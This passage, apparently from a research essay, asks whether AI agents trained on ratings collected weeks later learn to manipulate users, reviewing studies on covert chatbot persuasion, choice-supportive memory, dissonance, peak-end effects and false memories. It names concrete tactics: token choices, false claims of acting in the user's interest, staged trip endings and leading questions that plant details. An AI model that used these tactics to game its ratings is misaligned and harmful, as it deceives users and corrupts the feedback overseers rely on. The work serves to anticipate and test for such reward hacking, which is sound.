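Carroll and colleagues find no length of time that removes every incentive to influence users, and they don't conclude that developers should always collect feedback as early as possible. Clickbait gets clicks today but makes users lose trust in the recommendations, so a system rewarded only for the next click will choose it, while one rewarded for clicks over a longer period may not. YouTube explored longer periods partly for this reason. But a longer period also lets an agent influence users over many steps and gives it more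 time to benefit from that influence.

### Late rewards are hard to learn from

Defenders of delayed ratings can argue that an agent would struggle to learn to influence users gradually. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harmful behavior than training over one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

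Netflix avoids the wait by training on proxies, and *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a similar approach for a recommendation system meant to bring users back. The system learns to predict whether a user will open a recommended item and what they will do next, and it uses those predictions in place of data on whether the user later returns.

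Late rewards also make real improvements harder to learn, and may hinder them more than attempts to influence the rating. Many reinforcement learning methods give an action less credit the longer the reward takes to arrive. If credit shrinks by 10% a day, a message sent the day before the rating gets 90% of the full credit, while a hotel chosen 60 days before gets about 0.2%. A method that gives every action equal credit avoids this bias but needs many more ratings to identify which actions mattered. Late rewards therefore make a month-long campaign hard to learn, but a well-timed message just before the rating could be among the easiest behaviors for an agent to learn.

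### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

There is also good evidence that slow, covert influence can be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had people use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

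The hidden campaign moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by an estimated 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the hidden campaign had a detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. But even among people who did hear the chatbot's argument, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as people with few, but were no more persuaded.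 The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

The hidden campaign also made people like the product less. They were more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to find theirs biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, but unfavorable to an agent that depends on ratings.

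This is the strongest evidence against the critics, because it comes from real people using a chatbot over many weeks. The travel case still differs in that a travel assistant can naturally ask how the trip went, while a chatbot has to wait for someone to bring up the economy. Timing may also help the assistant. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect on the scale was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure, although the researchers warn that such comparisons are not causal. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favorably. Opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later, so influence early in a 30-day interval could last until the end.

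The chatbot also followed fixed instructions, and nobody trained it on the results. An agent trained on ratings would try many messages and learn to repeat the ones that worked. However, the researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, while a traveler has experienced the trip firsthand. That could make an opinion of the trip much harder to change, unless the agent can also affect what the traveler remembers, as experiments on false memories suggest it might.

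### Familiarity may be enough

An agent might raise its rating without persuading anyone. In the four weeks before the hidden campaign began, participants' average rating of their experience with the chatbot rose from 3.75 to 3.90 out of 5, and their trust in it from 3.27 to 3.42. The researchers paid them to complete weekly tasks, and some of the rise may reflect participants learning to use the chatbot well.

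*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found a similar pattern over a shorter period. In the study, 992 people discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot drew on earlier conversations, another's on a long survey about the user, and a third's had no personal information. In all three groups, people found the chatbot more competent and useful as the days went by, felt closer to it, and became more receptive to its advice. Ratings of competence, usefulness and closeness each rose by 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations per session. Personalization made no significant difference to these increases, so repeated contact seems to have mattered more than what the chatbot knew about the user.

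The study had no group that answered the same questions without using a chatbot, so some of the rise could come from being asked every day. Ratings of how appropriate the replies were stayed flat, however, so the rise was not a general drift toward higher scores. Participants also weren't rating advice whose results they had seen. Someone who finds an assistant pleasant and competent might still give it two stars if the holiday it recommended went badly. But if familiarity carries over to delayed ratings, an agent would benefit from staying in contact with the user before the rating, whatever the topic, and a filter that checks messages for persuasion would have nothing to remove.

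Akbulut and colleagues also found that people in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The exception was the group whose chatbot drew on the survey. This could affect delayed ratings because users sometimes learn from other people that an agent was wrong, as happened with the outdated workplace policy in the browser-extension trial.

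## Whether users come to favour their choices unprompted

An agent that sent no messages after a trip might still get an inflated rating. People tend to remember an option they chose as better than it was, or one they rejected as worse, which psychologists call choice-supportive memory. A traveler who picked one hotel over another may, a month later, remember it as having advantages that the other hotel had. This mistake is part of the unprompted error if the agent did nothing to encourage it.

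Training can reward an agent for gaming ratings if the agent can increase users' bias toward their own choices, for instance by changing who seems to have made the choice. If every traveler added 0.2 stars for having chosen the trip, every version of the assistant would gain the same 0.2 stars, and training would favor none of them. Psychologists have tested what affects this bias, but mostly with people who chose between short descriptions and had no AI agent to help them, so applying their results to a travel assistant is an extrapolation.

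### Four ways to misremember a choice

*Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which people chose between options that each had several features and later took a memory test. It sorts their errors into four kinds. In the examples below, a traveler has chosen a hotel by the harbor over one in the old town.

| Kind of error | What the traveler gets wrong | Evidence |
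|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Credits the harbor hotel with a free breakfast that the old-town hotel offered | Solid in recognition tests |
| Fact distortion | Remembers the 20-minute walk from the harbor hotel to the beach as 10 minutes | Few experiments |
| False memory | Remembers an airport shuttle that neither hotel advertised | Few experiments, mostly indirect |
| Selective forgetting | Remembers the harbor hotel's sea view but forgets the warning about noise | Very limited |

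In a recognition test, people see a feature, such as the free breakfast, and say which option it belonged to or that it is new. Every experiment in the review that looked for misattribution this way found it. Recall tests, in which people produce the features themselves, are closer to what people do in everyday life, but researchers have seldom used them. Depping and Freund used recall tests in two experiments with 261 younger and older adults, with travel packages and hospitals as the options. They found no significant bias toward the chosen option after seven minutes.

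The evidence for false memories comes mainly from recognition tests in which people said that a new feature had belonged to one of the options. They may have been guessing. Fact distortion has clearer support, but from only two groups of researchers. In one group's experiments on apartments, the distortion seems to have begun before the choice, because people saw new facts about the option already in the lead as more favorable than they were. If that is right, an assistant that made one hotel look like the early favorite could affect how the traveler remembered later details.

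The delays in these experiments are also much shorter than 30 days. None of the experiments in the review waited longer than two days, and one that compared two days with 30 minutes found no significant difference in the bias. *Decision-making and Memory* (Helin, 2022) tested memory over a month, but it measured how much of a story people remembered. Making a decision about a moral dilemma did not change this amount after a day, and the kind of decision made no difference over a month. People can remember just as much, though, and still misremember details in favour of their choice.

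### How the original experiments worked

Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked American students to choose between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates, each described with good and bad features. One roommate was good at resolving conflicts but often drank until they passed out, while the other was happy to lend out a car but left dirty laundry around. After choosing, the students spent 5 or 45 minutes on unrelated questionnaires. They then saw a list of old and new features and had to say whether each belonged to the first option, the second or neither.

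To measure the bias, the researchers first calculated how far a student's answers favored one option, A, over the other, B:

favor toward A = (share of good features attributed to A + share of bad features attributed to B) − (share of bad features attributed to A + share of good features attributed to B)

They then measured how many standard deviations each result was from the average for everyone in the same scenario, and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. The comparison is necessary because one roommate may be more appealing. The average score is zero if students who chose B remember A as fondly as those who chose A do, and positive only if those who chose A remember A more fondly.

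The average was positive in every scenario, ranging from 0.22 for the job candidates and the blind dates to 0.44 for one group that chose between the roommates. Another group crossed out the roommate they didn't want instead of circling the one they did, and their memories also favored the roommate they kept, with a score of 0.28.

Even so, the students assigned most of the features they recognized to the right option (74–87% of the good features and 84–95% of the bad ones, depending on the scenario). The bias mostly affected good features. For bad features, the score differed significantly from zero only in the two larger roommate groups, and students recognized bad features better than good ones throughout. If memories of trips work the same way, a traveler might credit the hotel they chose with a few merits it lacked but would still remember problems such as noise.

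Mather and colleagues explain much of the bias as inference. A student who can't recall which roommate had the car may assume, perhaps unconsciously, that they picked the better roommate and that the car was probably part of the reason. In the two larger roommate groups, students also tended to credit their choice with good features that neither description mentioned, so the bias in those groups can't have come only from paying more attention to the chosen option's good points at the start. The choices were hypothetical, which suggests that the bias doesn't require strong feelings. For a real choice, the wish to have chosen well might strengthen the bias, but people may also remember an important decision in more detail and have less need to guess.

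### When someone else chooses in the user's interest

If the bias comes from people assuming they picked the better option, it should depend on how they believe the choice was made. A personal agent often chooses for the user, so it matters whether people also favor options that were chosen for them.

Benney and Henkel (2006), in *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, compared three groups totaling 172 adults. One group chose freely among options that included restaurants, movie theaters and department stores. The researchers assigned options to the other two groups, telling one that the assignment was random and the other that it was in their best interest, based on their personality profile. Half an hour later, people who had chosen freely and people who believed the assignment was in their best interest both remembered their options too favorably. According to Lind and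 colleagues, these two groups did not differ significantly, while people with random assignments slightly favored the option they had not received.

This matters for AI advice because personal assistants routinely explain their choices this way. An assistant might write that it booked the harbor hotel because the traveler likes quiet places near the sea. This explanation can be true and useful, since it lets the traveler correct a mistaken assumption. But the two assigned groups differed only in what they believed about the assignment. An assistant that chose the hotel for some other reason, such as a commission, might gain just as much from saying it chose the hotel to suit the traveler's tastes.

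It is uncertain whether this effect would last through a real stay. Benney and Henkel's participants had half an hour between the choice and the test, and they judged descriptions rather than meals they had eaten. A traveler who has spent two weeks in a hotel beside a building site has better evidence about it than the agent's assurance that it would suit them. The effect is more likely to matter when the choice turned out reasonably well and the traveler has no strong reason to doubt that the agent chose carefully.

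### When users are wrong about what they chose

Henkel and Mather's *Memory attributions for choices* (2007) separated what people had chosen from what they believed they had chosen. In the first experiment, 80 students made five choices, each between two options, such as two cars or two apartments, and returned two days later. Fifty misremembered at least one choice. For those choices, their memories favored the option they thought they had chosen over the one they had really chosen, with an average score of 0.56.

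The belief might not have caused the bias, though. A student who vividly remembered one car's faults might have concluded that they had rejected it. Henkel and Mather therefore controlled the belief in a second experiment. When students came back after a week, one option in each pair was already circled, and the researchers told them it was the one they had selected. This was true for two of the choices in the analysis and false for the other two.

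Among the 48 students included in the analysis, the bias was about as strong after false reminders (0.50) as after true ones (0.47). The students also gave reasons for choices they had not made, much as people do in studies of choice blindness. They rated features as more vivid when those features favored the supposed choice, even if the features had been in neither description. A user's confidence in a clear memory is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

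The researchers left out 13 students who had doubted a false reminder or given no reasons for a false choice. Only four of the 61 students said they thought they had chosen differently, but the result still describes people who accepted the claim, and some users will check their booking history. The experiment also had no group without reminders, so it doesn't show how much a true reminder adds to the bias people would have had anyway.

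An assistant might be able to make a choice feel more like the user's own than it was without lying outright. Suppose it selected a hotel, recommended it and asked the traveler to confirm. If it later wrote about "the hotel you picked", the traveler would have little reason to object, because they did approve the booking.

### Dissonance reduction

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance offers another explanation for why people come to favor their choices. He proposed that people feel uncomfortable when a belief conflicts with another belief or with their own behavior. They may ease the discomfort by changing an attitude, which is called dissonance reduction. A traveler who spent their savings on a dull holiday might decide that it had been restful. If this happened reliably, an agent could raise its ratings just by making users feel responsible for their choices.

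Researchers have tested the idea with the free-choice method, in which people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated equally, and then rate everything again. In many experiments, ratings rose for the chosen item and fell for the rejected one. The usual interpretation is that giving up an equally attractive option creates dissonance, which people reduce by changing how much they like the two items.

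In 2010 Chen and Risen objected that this pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change, because a rating is an approximate measure of how much someone likes something. Suppose a traveler would on average rate Lisbon 7 and Athens 5, but happens to give both a 6 at first. Offered the choice, they will probably take Lisbon because they already prefer it. When they rate the cities again, their ratings will tend to return to 7 and 5. The gap then grows from 0 to 2 points because the first ratings were inaccurate, not because the traveler chose Lisbon.

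One remedy is to have some people give both ratings before they choose. Choosing can't have caused any gap that opens between their ratings, so researchers can subtract that gap from the one found in the ordinary procedure. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* describes the flaw as severe enough to cast doubt on most earlier studies. It also reports that Izuma and colleagues added control conditions and concluded that the flaw could not fully explain the effect.

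A different solution is to use a choice that can't reflect any existing preference. Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, borrowed such a method from Sharot and colleagues. Twenty people rated 240 computer-generated faces. The researchers then told them that two faces would flash on the screen too briefly to see properly, and asked them to pick the one they preferred by intuition. The flash actually showed two copies of an unrelated face. Participants then saw two faces they had earlier rated equally, with a frame around the one they had supposedly picked. When they rated the faces again, they liked the "chosen" face more than before, while their rating of the other did not change significantly.

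Liking did not rise when participants had to pick the less preferred face or the rounder one. Nakamura and Kawabata note that dissonance theory can't fully explain this, since picking the less preferred face should also create a conflict. In a final experiment, the change in liking persisted even after participants learned that their choices had been random. With about 20 people per experiment, these results are far from conclusive, but they fit Henkel and Mather's finding that people favored something they only believed they had chosen. The change may also last, since in other work by Sharot and colleagues, choosing between vacation destinations altered people's preferences for at least two and a half years. However, people in that study rated the destinations, not anyone's help in planning a trip.

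### The large replication

The second classic method is induced compliance, in which people do something that goes against their views. For example, researchers might have students write an essay supporting higher tuition fees, reminding some that they are free to refuse and simply instructing the others to write. Students who feel free to refuse can't attribute their essay to an instruction, so the theory predicts that they will feel more dissonance and become more supportive of higher fees.

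*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this prediction. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. The researchers based the procedure on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people per group and an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. They planned to recruit enough people to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

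The reminder made students feel freer to refuse. They rated this freedom 6.50 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.44 among students who received only an instruction. But the reminder had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Support for the policy averaged 2.60 out of 9 among students who received the reminder and 2.66 among those who did not, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04).

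Students in both groups did end up less opposed to the policy than students who wrote on a neutral topic. Thinking up arguments may be enough to shift an opinion, whether or not people feel they had a choice. If so, an assistant that asked travelers to write down what was good about a trip might affect their ratings more than one that reminded them they had chosen to go.

Some critics replied that the instructed students had felt moderately free, so both groups might have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that the low-choice group felt even freer in nine earlier studies, yet researchers still interpreted those results as support for the theory. Most of the earlier experiments they list had fewer than 30 people per group. None had a preregistered plan, and such a plan would have made it harder to select favourable results.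 Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the whole theory, because they tested only one method.

Small studies have probably inflated related findings too. *Vicarious Dissonance* (Jaubert, Fillon and colleagues, 2024) combined 24 studies on whether people feel dissonance when a member of their own group acts inconsistently. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations, but one correction for publication bias reduced it to 0.22.

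Even if dissonance works as Festinger thought, it need not raise an agent's rating. *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2018) describes other ways of easing the discomfort, such as playing down the importance of the behavior or denying responsibility for it. A disappointed traveler could decide that one holiday doesn't matter much, or that the assistant had talked them into it. Blaming the assistant would probably lower its rating.

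### What an agent could exploit

An assistant is more likely to succeed by exploiting what users believe about a choice than by relying on them to talk themselves into liking a bad trip. The best-supported way to do this is to make users feel that they made the choice themselves. For example, the assistant could find the hotel it wants to book, add a clearly worse one, and let the traveler choose between them. The choice would be real but would hardly affect the outcome. If people who choose freely remember what they chose more favorably, training on delayed ratings could make such token choices more common.

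Developers couldn't treat every request for a decision as gaming, because travelers know things about their own tastes that the assistant doesn't. Asking travelers whether they would rather be near the beach or the museums may improve the trip as well as strengthen their sense of ownership. The token choice, by contrast, would raise the score without improving the trip.

Claiming to act in the user's interest would be even easier, since it takes only a sentence. The evidence for this step is weaker than the evidence on free choice because it comes from a single experiment with a half-hour delay. The assistant could also encourage the bias later by asking users about their feelings. In one experiment that Lind and colleagues review, younger adults who thought back on how they had felt about the options showed more choice-supportive memory than those who had reviewed the facts, although both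 groups remembered the features equally well.

We can't tell from this evidence how many stars such a step would add to a rating. The memory experiments measured which features people attributed to which option, and a traveler could credit a free breakfast to the wrong hotel without changing their rating. A developer could test the effect on ratings more directly by randomly varying the wording sent to travelers with similar bookings, using phrases such as "the hotel you picked" and "your hotel", and comparing their ratings a month after the trip. If the ratings differed, the wording would have caused a contact effect.

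## How far the best moment and the ending decide a rating

A traveler who remembers a trip accurately can still misjudge it, because a rating reduces two weeks to one number and some moments count more than others. People tend to judge a past experience more by its most intense moment and its final one than by its average or length, which is called the peak-end effect. They also tend to show duration neglect, which means the length of an experience adds little to their overall judgment once we account for how it felt. An assistant could exploit both tendencies when it plans a trip.

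The founding experiments involved films, cold water and a medical procedure, so applying them to an AI agent's ratings is again an extrapolation.

### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

If people judge an experience by adding up how good or bad each moment was, extra minutes of pleasure should always make their rating better and extra minutes of pain should always make it worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman tested this in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (1993) by showing 32 students plotless film clips, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some unpleasant (an amputation). Each student saw some clips in full and only about the first third of others. They moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, then rated the whole clip.

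For pleasant clips, the most extreme and final slider ratings together had an average correlation of 0.78 with the overall rating, where 1 would be a perfect match. For unpleasant clips, the correlation was 0.69, slightly below the 0.76 for the most extreme rating alone. Clip length had a correlation of only 0.13 with the overall rating for pleasant clips and 0.25 for unpleasant ones, and both fell to almost zero once the researchers controlled for the most extreme and final ratings. Students rated 100 seconds of a puppy playing with a flower slightly lower than 33 seconds of it, probably because they were bored by the end.

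People may even choose more pain over less if it ends better. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. They also held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one. So did 24 of 37 people in a second experiment that dropped the moment-by-moment ratings, which suggests that giving those ratings had not caused the preference.

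On average, the students knew that the longer trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use that knowledge when they chose. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water for the extra half-minute if offered a towel instead. A traveler could likewise know that ten of fourteen days were dull and still give the trip four stars.

The best causal evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003). The researchers randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The added minutes were uncomfortable but hurt less than the earlier part of the procedure.

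| | Ordinary procedure | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total discomfort, rated afterwards (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The half-point drop in remembered discomfort is about 0.2 standard deviations, so the ending had only a small effect. The difference in return rates was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings, so it could have been chance. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* discusses whether doctors should prolong a procedure for this purpose.

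Improving the ending changed what patients in the same trial reported, but their average pain during the procedure was a better guide to how much discomfort they remembered. Average pain correlated with remembered discomfort at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the worst pain and 0.33 for the final pain.

### Two trips

Suppose the travel assistant can plan one of two 14-day trips that cost the same, and the traveler would score each day from 0 to 10.

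| | Trip A | Trip B |
|---|---|---|
| Daily scores | 6 on all 14 days | 4 on 12 days, 9 on one, 8 on the last |
| Total | 84 | 65 |
| Average day | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Average of best day and last day | 6.0 | 8.5 |

Trip B might save money by using cheap, badly located hotels for most of the stay, then spend it on a balloon flight and a luxurious last night. Its average day is clearly worse than trip A's. But if travelers judged only by the best day and the last day, B would score 2.5 points higher than A. Training on such ratings would therefore favor plans like B.

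Real travelers probably give some weight to the other days too. Suppose a rating gives a weight of w to the average of the best and last days, and the remaining 1 − w to the average day. Trip A scores 6 whatever w is, while

score of trip B = 8.5w + 4.64(1 − w)

This exceeds 6 when w is above about 0.35. Trip B can therefore get the higher rating even if travelers give the average day nearly twice as much weight as the best and last days.

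The assistant could also get a higher rating just by changing the order of the days. If the 8 came in the middle of trip B and the trip ended on a 4, the average day would still be 4.6, but the average of the best and last days would fall from 8.5 to 6.5. Moving the good hotel to the last night would recover those two points at no cost. A sensible planner might do that anyway, and it does no harm if the other days stay the same. The larger risk is that the assistant spends less on ordinary days to pay for a few that travelers will remember.

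### Does this hold for real trips?

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined earlier studies and found a large peak-end effect that held up across the conditions examined. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across the 174 effect sizes in that analysis, ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the peak and end, and essentially zero with duration. It adds that the average over the whole experience predicts ratings about as well as the peak and end do.

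Experiences with better peaks and endings usually have better averages too, so in most existing data it is hard to tell whether people's ratings depend on the peak and ending or on the average. Developers can't count on this overlap once training begins, because an agent rewarded on ratings would have reason to find unusual plans, like trip B, where the best moments are excellent and the average is poor. Ratings that track the average well for ordinary trips could then track it less well for trips the agent has planned.

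How well the peak-end rule predicts a rating also depends on which extreme moment counts as the peak. In *Which Moments Matter*, Bosch, Ihme and Bohmann (2026) asked public transport passengers in three German cities to rate their journeys on their phones every five minutes and again on arrival. Across 2,576 journeys, the worst and last moments together predicted the final rating best, followed by the last moment alone and then the average. The usual peak-end rule did worse than all three. Passengers had filled in almost the same questionnaire shortly before the final one, so they may have partly repeated their last answer, but the pattern held when the researchers used the second-to-last rating instead.

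If travelers judged holidays this way, the two trips would tie at 6, because trip A would score 6 for both its worst day and its last, while trip B would score 4 and 8. The assistant could then raise its rating more by fixing the worst day than by adding a spectacular one. That would be a healthier incentive, though imperfect, since eleven mediocre days would count no more than one. But the result may not apply to holidays, because the average journey in the study lasted 32 minutes and a commuter has more reason to notice a delay than to hope for a wonderful moment.

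Other studies give the average more weight. In Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018), *Mental effort and discomfort*, 401 people did mental arithmetic for five to nine blocks of about a minute each. The discomfort they remembered correlated at 0.86 with their average discomfort during the task, 0.84 with the peak and 0.76 with the end, and was not significantly related to the task's length. In *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014) found that listeners' judgments of whole songs mostly followed the average, with peaks and endings adding to it.

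Unlike cold water, holidays also mix good and bad experiences. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film that begins cheerfully and turns violent. Straight afterwards, the most positive moment explained 42% of the differences in how students rated their feelings overall, and the average across scenes explained 29%. About a week later, the most positive moment explained 24% and the average 46%. The ending did not significantly predict the ratings at either time. However, the students had rated the individual scenes from memory, so the average may partly reflect how they already remembered the film.

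People who judge whole days seem to care even less about endings. Li and colleagues describe a study of three national samples in which the average, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted, best predicted how people rated the day. People largely ignored the day's ending, and peaks mattered mainly when they made comparisons. Perhaps the ending mattered little because most days end with an unmemorable routine of going to bed. The last day of a holiday is more distinctive, so this result doesn't settle how travelers would judge trip B.

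Two studies of actual holidays offer more direct evidence, but they disagree. Kemp and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues review, looked at holidays of 2 to 16 days and found that average happiness over 24-hour periods best predicted recalled happiness, both immediately afterwards and a month later. On that evidence, travelers would rate trip A higher. *Hedonic Evaluation over Short and Long Retention Intervals* found that peaks and endings predicted holiday ratings for a few weeks afterwards. An assistant's developer therefore can't be sure whether travelers would rate trip B higher.

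### Apps, clinics and chatbots

Evidence from software suggests that a better ending can take very little effort to produce. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, studied students who used a vocabulary app for a few minutes. In their first experiment, with 32 students, overall ratings correlated at 0.76 with the average of peak and end, and at 0.31 with the average of all pages. Learning eight words instead of four made no significant difference to the ratings.

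A second experiment changed only what came after the eight-word lesson. Some of the 56 students saw a redesigned version of the page announcing that they had finished, the final check-in page, or both. The redesigns added color and friendly cartoon figures. Either one raised ratings of the whole session, though adding the second raised them less than the first had. An agent that ends every task with a cheerful summary might similarly raise its ratings without doing the task any better.

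The redesign might also have helped students learn. Students who saw both new pages remembered more words than those who saw neither. But the pages appeared after the lesson, each group had only 14 students, and neither page alone produced a significant improvement over the plain version, so this result needs repeating.

The clinic study by Li and colleagues provides weaker evidence. They surveyed 324 patients a median of 4.1 minutes after a consultation at a hospital in Xinjiang, China. Trust in the doctor correlated with patients' ratings of the end of the visit (0.86), the process (0.84) and the supposed high points (0.83). These correlations are too close to show that the ending has special importance. Patients also answered all the questions at once, so anyone who liked the doctor may have given high marks throughout.

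People also give more weight to the end when they rate conversational systems. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), a successful suggestion in the last turn affected people's overall impression more than earlier turns did. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) reports that ratings of later turns tended to be more closely related to the final score. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone looking for a restaurant has good reason to care most about whether the system eventually found one. Both studies predate current agents, and people have little time to forget the beginning of a short chat.

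### How long to wait

A rating requested on the journey home is probably the easiest to influence through a good ending, because the last day is still fresh in travelers' minds. Asking later should reduce that influence. *Hedonic Evaluation over Short and Long Retention Intervals* (2012) reports that peaks and endings predicted people's judgments only over short intervals, and places the change somewhere between three and seven weeks. According to Strijbosch and colleagues, the holidaymakers in that study gave ratings the day after returning, three weeks later and seven weeks later, and peaks and endings no longer predicted the seven-week ratings.

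A rating after 30 days falls inside that range, so it may or may not be late enough. The first colonoscopy study, which Kahneman and colleagues summarize, asked patients for a second judgment after a month. The worst and final moments still predicted that judgment, but the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, did not. The same may not hold for pleasure, or for longer experiences such as a holiday. For the virtual-reality film, the average overtook the peak as a predictor within a week. No single delay is therefore likely to suit every kind of help an agent gives.

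A longer wait could reduce the advantage of a staged ending, but it could also make the score less informative about the particular trip. Over long intervals, people in the 2012 experiments combined memories of the event with general knowledge, as Finley and colleagues argue phone users do. A traveler who no longer remembers much about the hotels may fall back on the belief that the assistant usually plans well, and so might give trips A and B nearly the same rating. An assistant that has become familiar and pleasant over months of contact could benefit from such beliefs even after a badly planned holiday.

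Continuing contact also makes it less clear what counts as the end. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment by Fredrickson in which people talked with a new acquaintance over several hours. Those who thought they would not meet again judged the whole relationship largely by how they had felt in the last conversation, but those who expected to continue on another day did not. The trip is over when the user is asked about it, but the user may expect to keep using the assistant. The last day could therefore affect the user's answer about the trip much more than their answer about the assistant.

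A developer could ask the same travelers for a rating on the day they return and again after seven weeks. If one kind of plan scored well at first and then lost its lead, a strong ending would be a plausible explanation. But if plans like trip B kept their lead, the developer would need scores collected on the ordinary days of the trip to find out whether travelers had enjoyed those trips more.

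## Whether conversation can change what users remember happened

An agent could also try to change what a traveler remembers about the trip itself. Suppose the hotel's air conditioning failed on three nights, but by day 30 the traveler remembers only one. The rating may rise even though the stay was no better. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that misleading information can change how people recall an event, and experiments since 2024 suggest that chatbots can have the same effect. These studies mostly tested memory for films, pictures or articles, so applying them to a user's own holiday takes some extrapolation.

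### The misinformation effect

The misinformation effect is a change in memory of an event caused by misleading information encountered afterwards. In a typical experiment, people watch a film of an event, encounter a false detail about it, and then take a memory test. The American psychologist Elizabeth Loftus did much of the early work. She and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and found that their estimates of the cars' speed depended on the verb in the question, such as "smashed" or "contacted". In her best-known result, which *False memories to fake news* (2026) cites, people who had seen a stop sign remembered a yield sign.

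Loftus described slipping a false detail into a question that seems to be about something else as one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory, according to The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*. If an assistant asked a traveler, "Did you have breakfast on your private terrace?", the traveler would think about breakfast and might not consider whether the terrace was private.

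People can even come to remember whole events that never happened, according to research summarized in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, 25% of participants reported a false memory of getting lost in a shopping mall as children, and a larger replication found 35%. An analysis of eight studies with 423 people found an average rate of 30.4% for such planted events. The rate rose to 46.1% when the suggestion used personal information, asked people to imagine the event and included no photo of it. A personal agent would have plenty of personal information to use. But a trip that ended last month is easier to check than a story about early childhood, because the traveler has photos, receipts and perhaps a companion to ask.

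Psychologists have three main explanations for the misinformation effect. People may remember both the event and the later message but confuse the two sources, so they remember seeing a terrace at the hotel when they only read about it in a message. Or the message may change the original memory, by blending with it or making it harder to retrieve. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) describes several versions of this second explanation. Or the memory may not change at all, and people who never noticed a detail may accept what someone tells them.

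Any of these could raise a rating, but they differ in how easily a developer could undo the damage. A warning can't restore a memory that no longer exists, but it can prompt people to think about where a detail came from. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) cites research in which warnings given after the misinformation still reduced its effect, so at least some of the original memories seem to survive.

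### Advertising after a taste of orange juice

Kathryn Braun's *Postexperience Advertising Effects on Consumer Memory* (1999) reports the experiment closest to a product rating, though it involved no AI. She had people taste orange juice, some of which she had spoiled with vinegar and salt. Participants who then saw advertising that praised the brand remembered the juice as tasting better than those who saw no advertising did, even when the juice had been bad.

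Braun attributed the effect to source confusion, in which people mixed the advertisement's words and images with their memory of the taste. Motivation may also have played a part, if people searched their memories for evidence that agreed with the advertisement. The advertising changed how good the experience seemed in retrospect, which is much closer to what a rating measures than memory of a road sign is. The result also suggests that a message can improve a memory by describing an experience in attractive terms, without making a specific false claim that a filter could detect.

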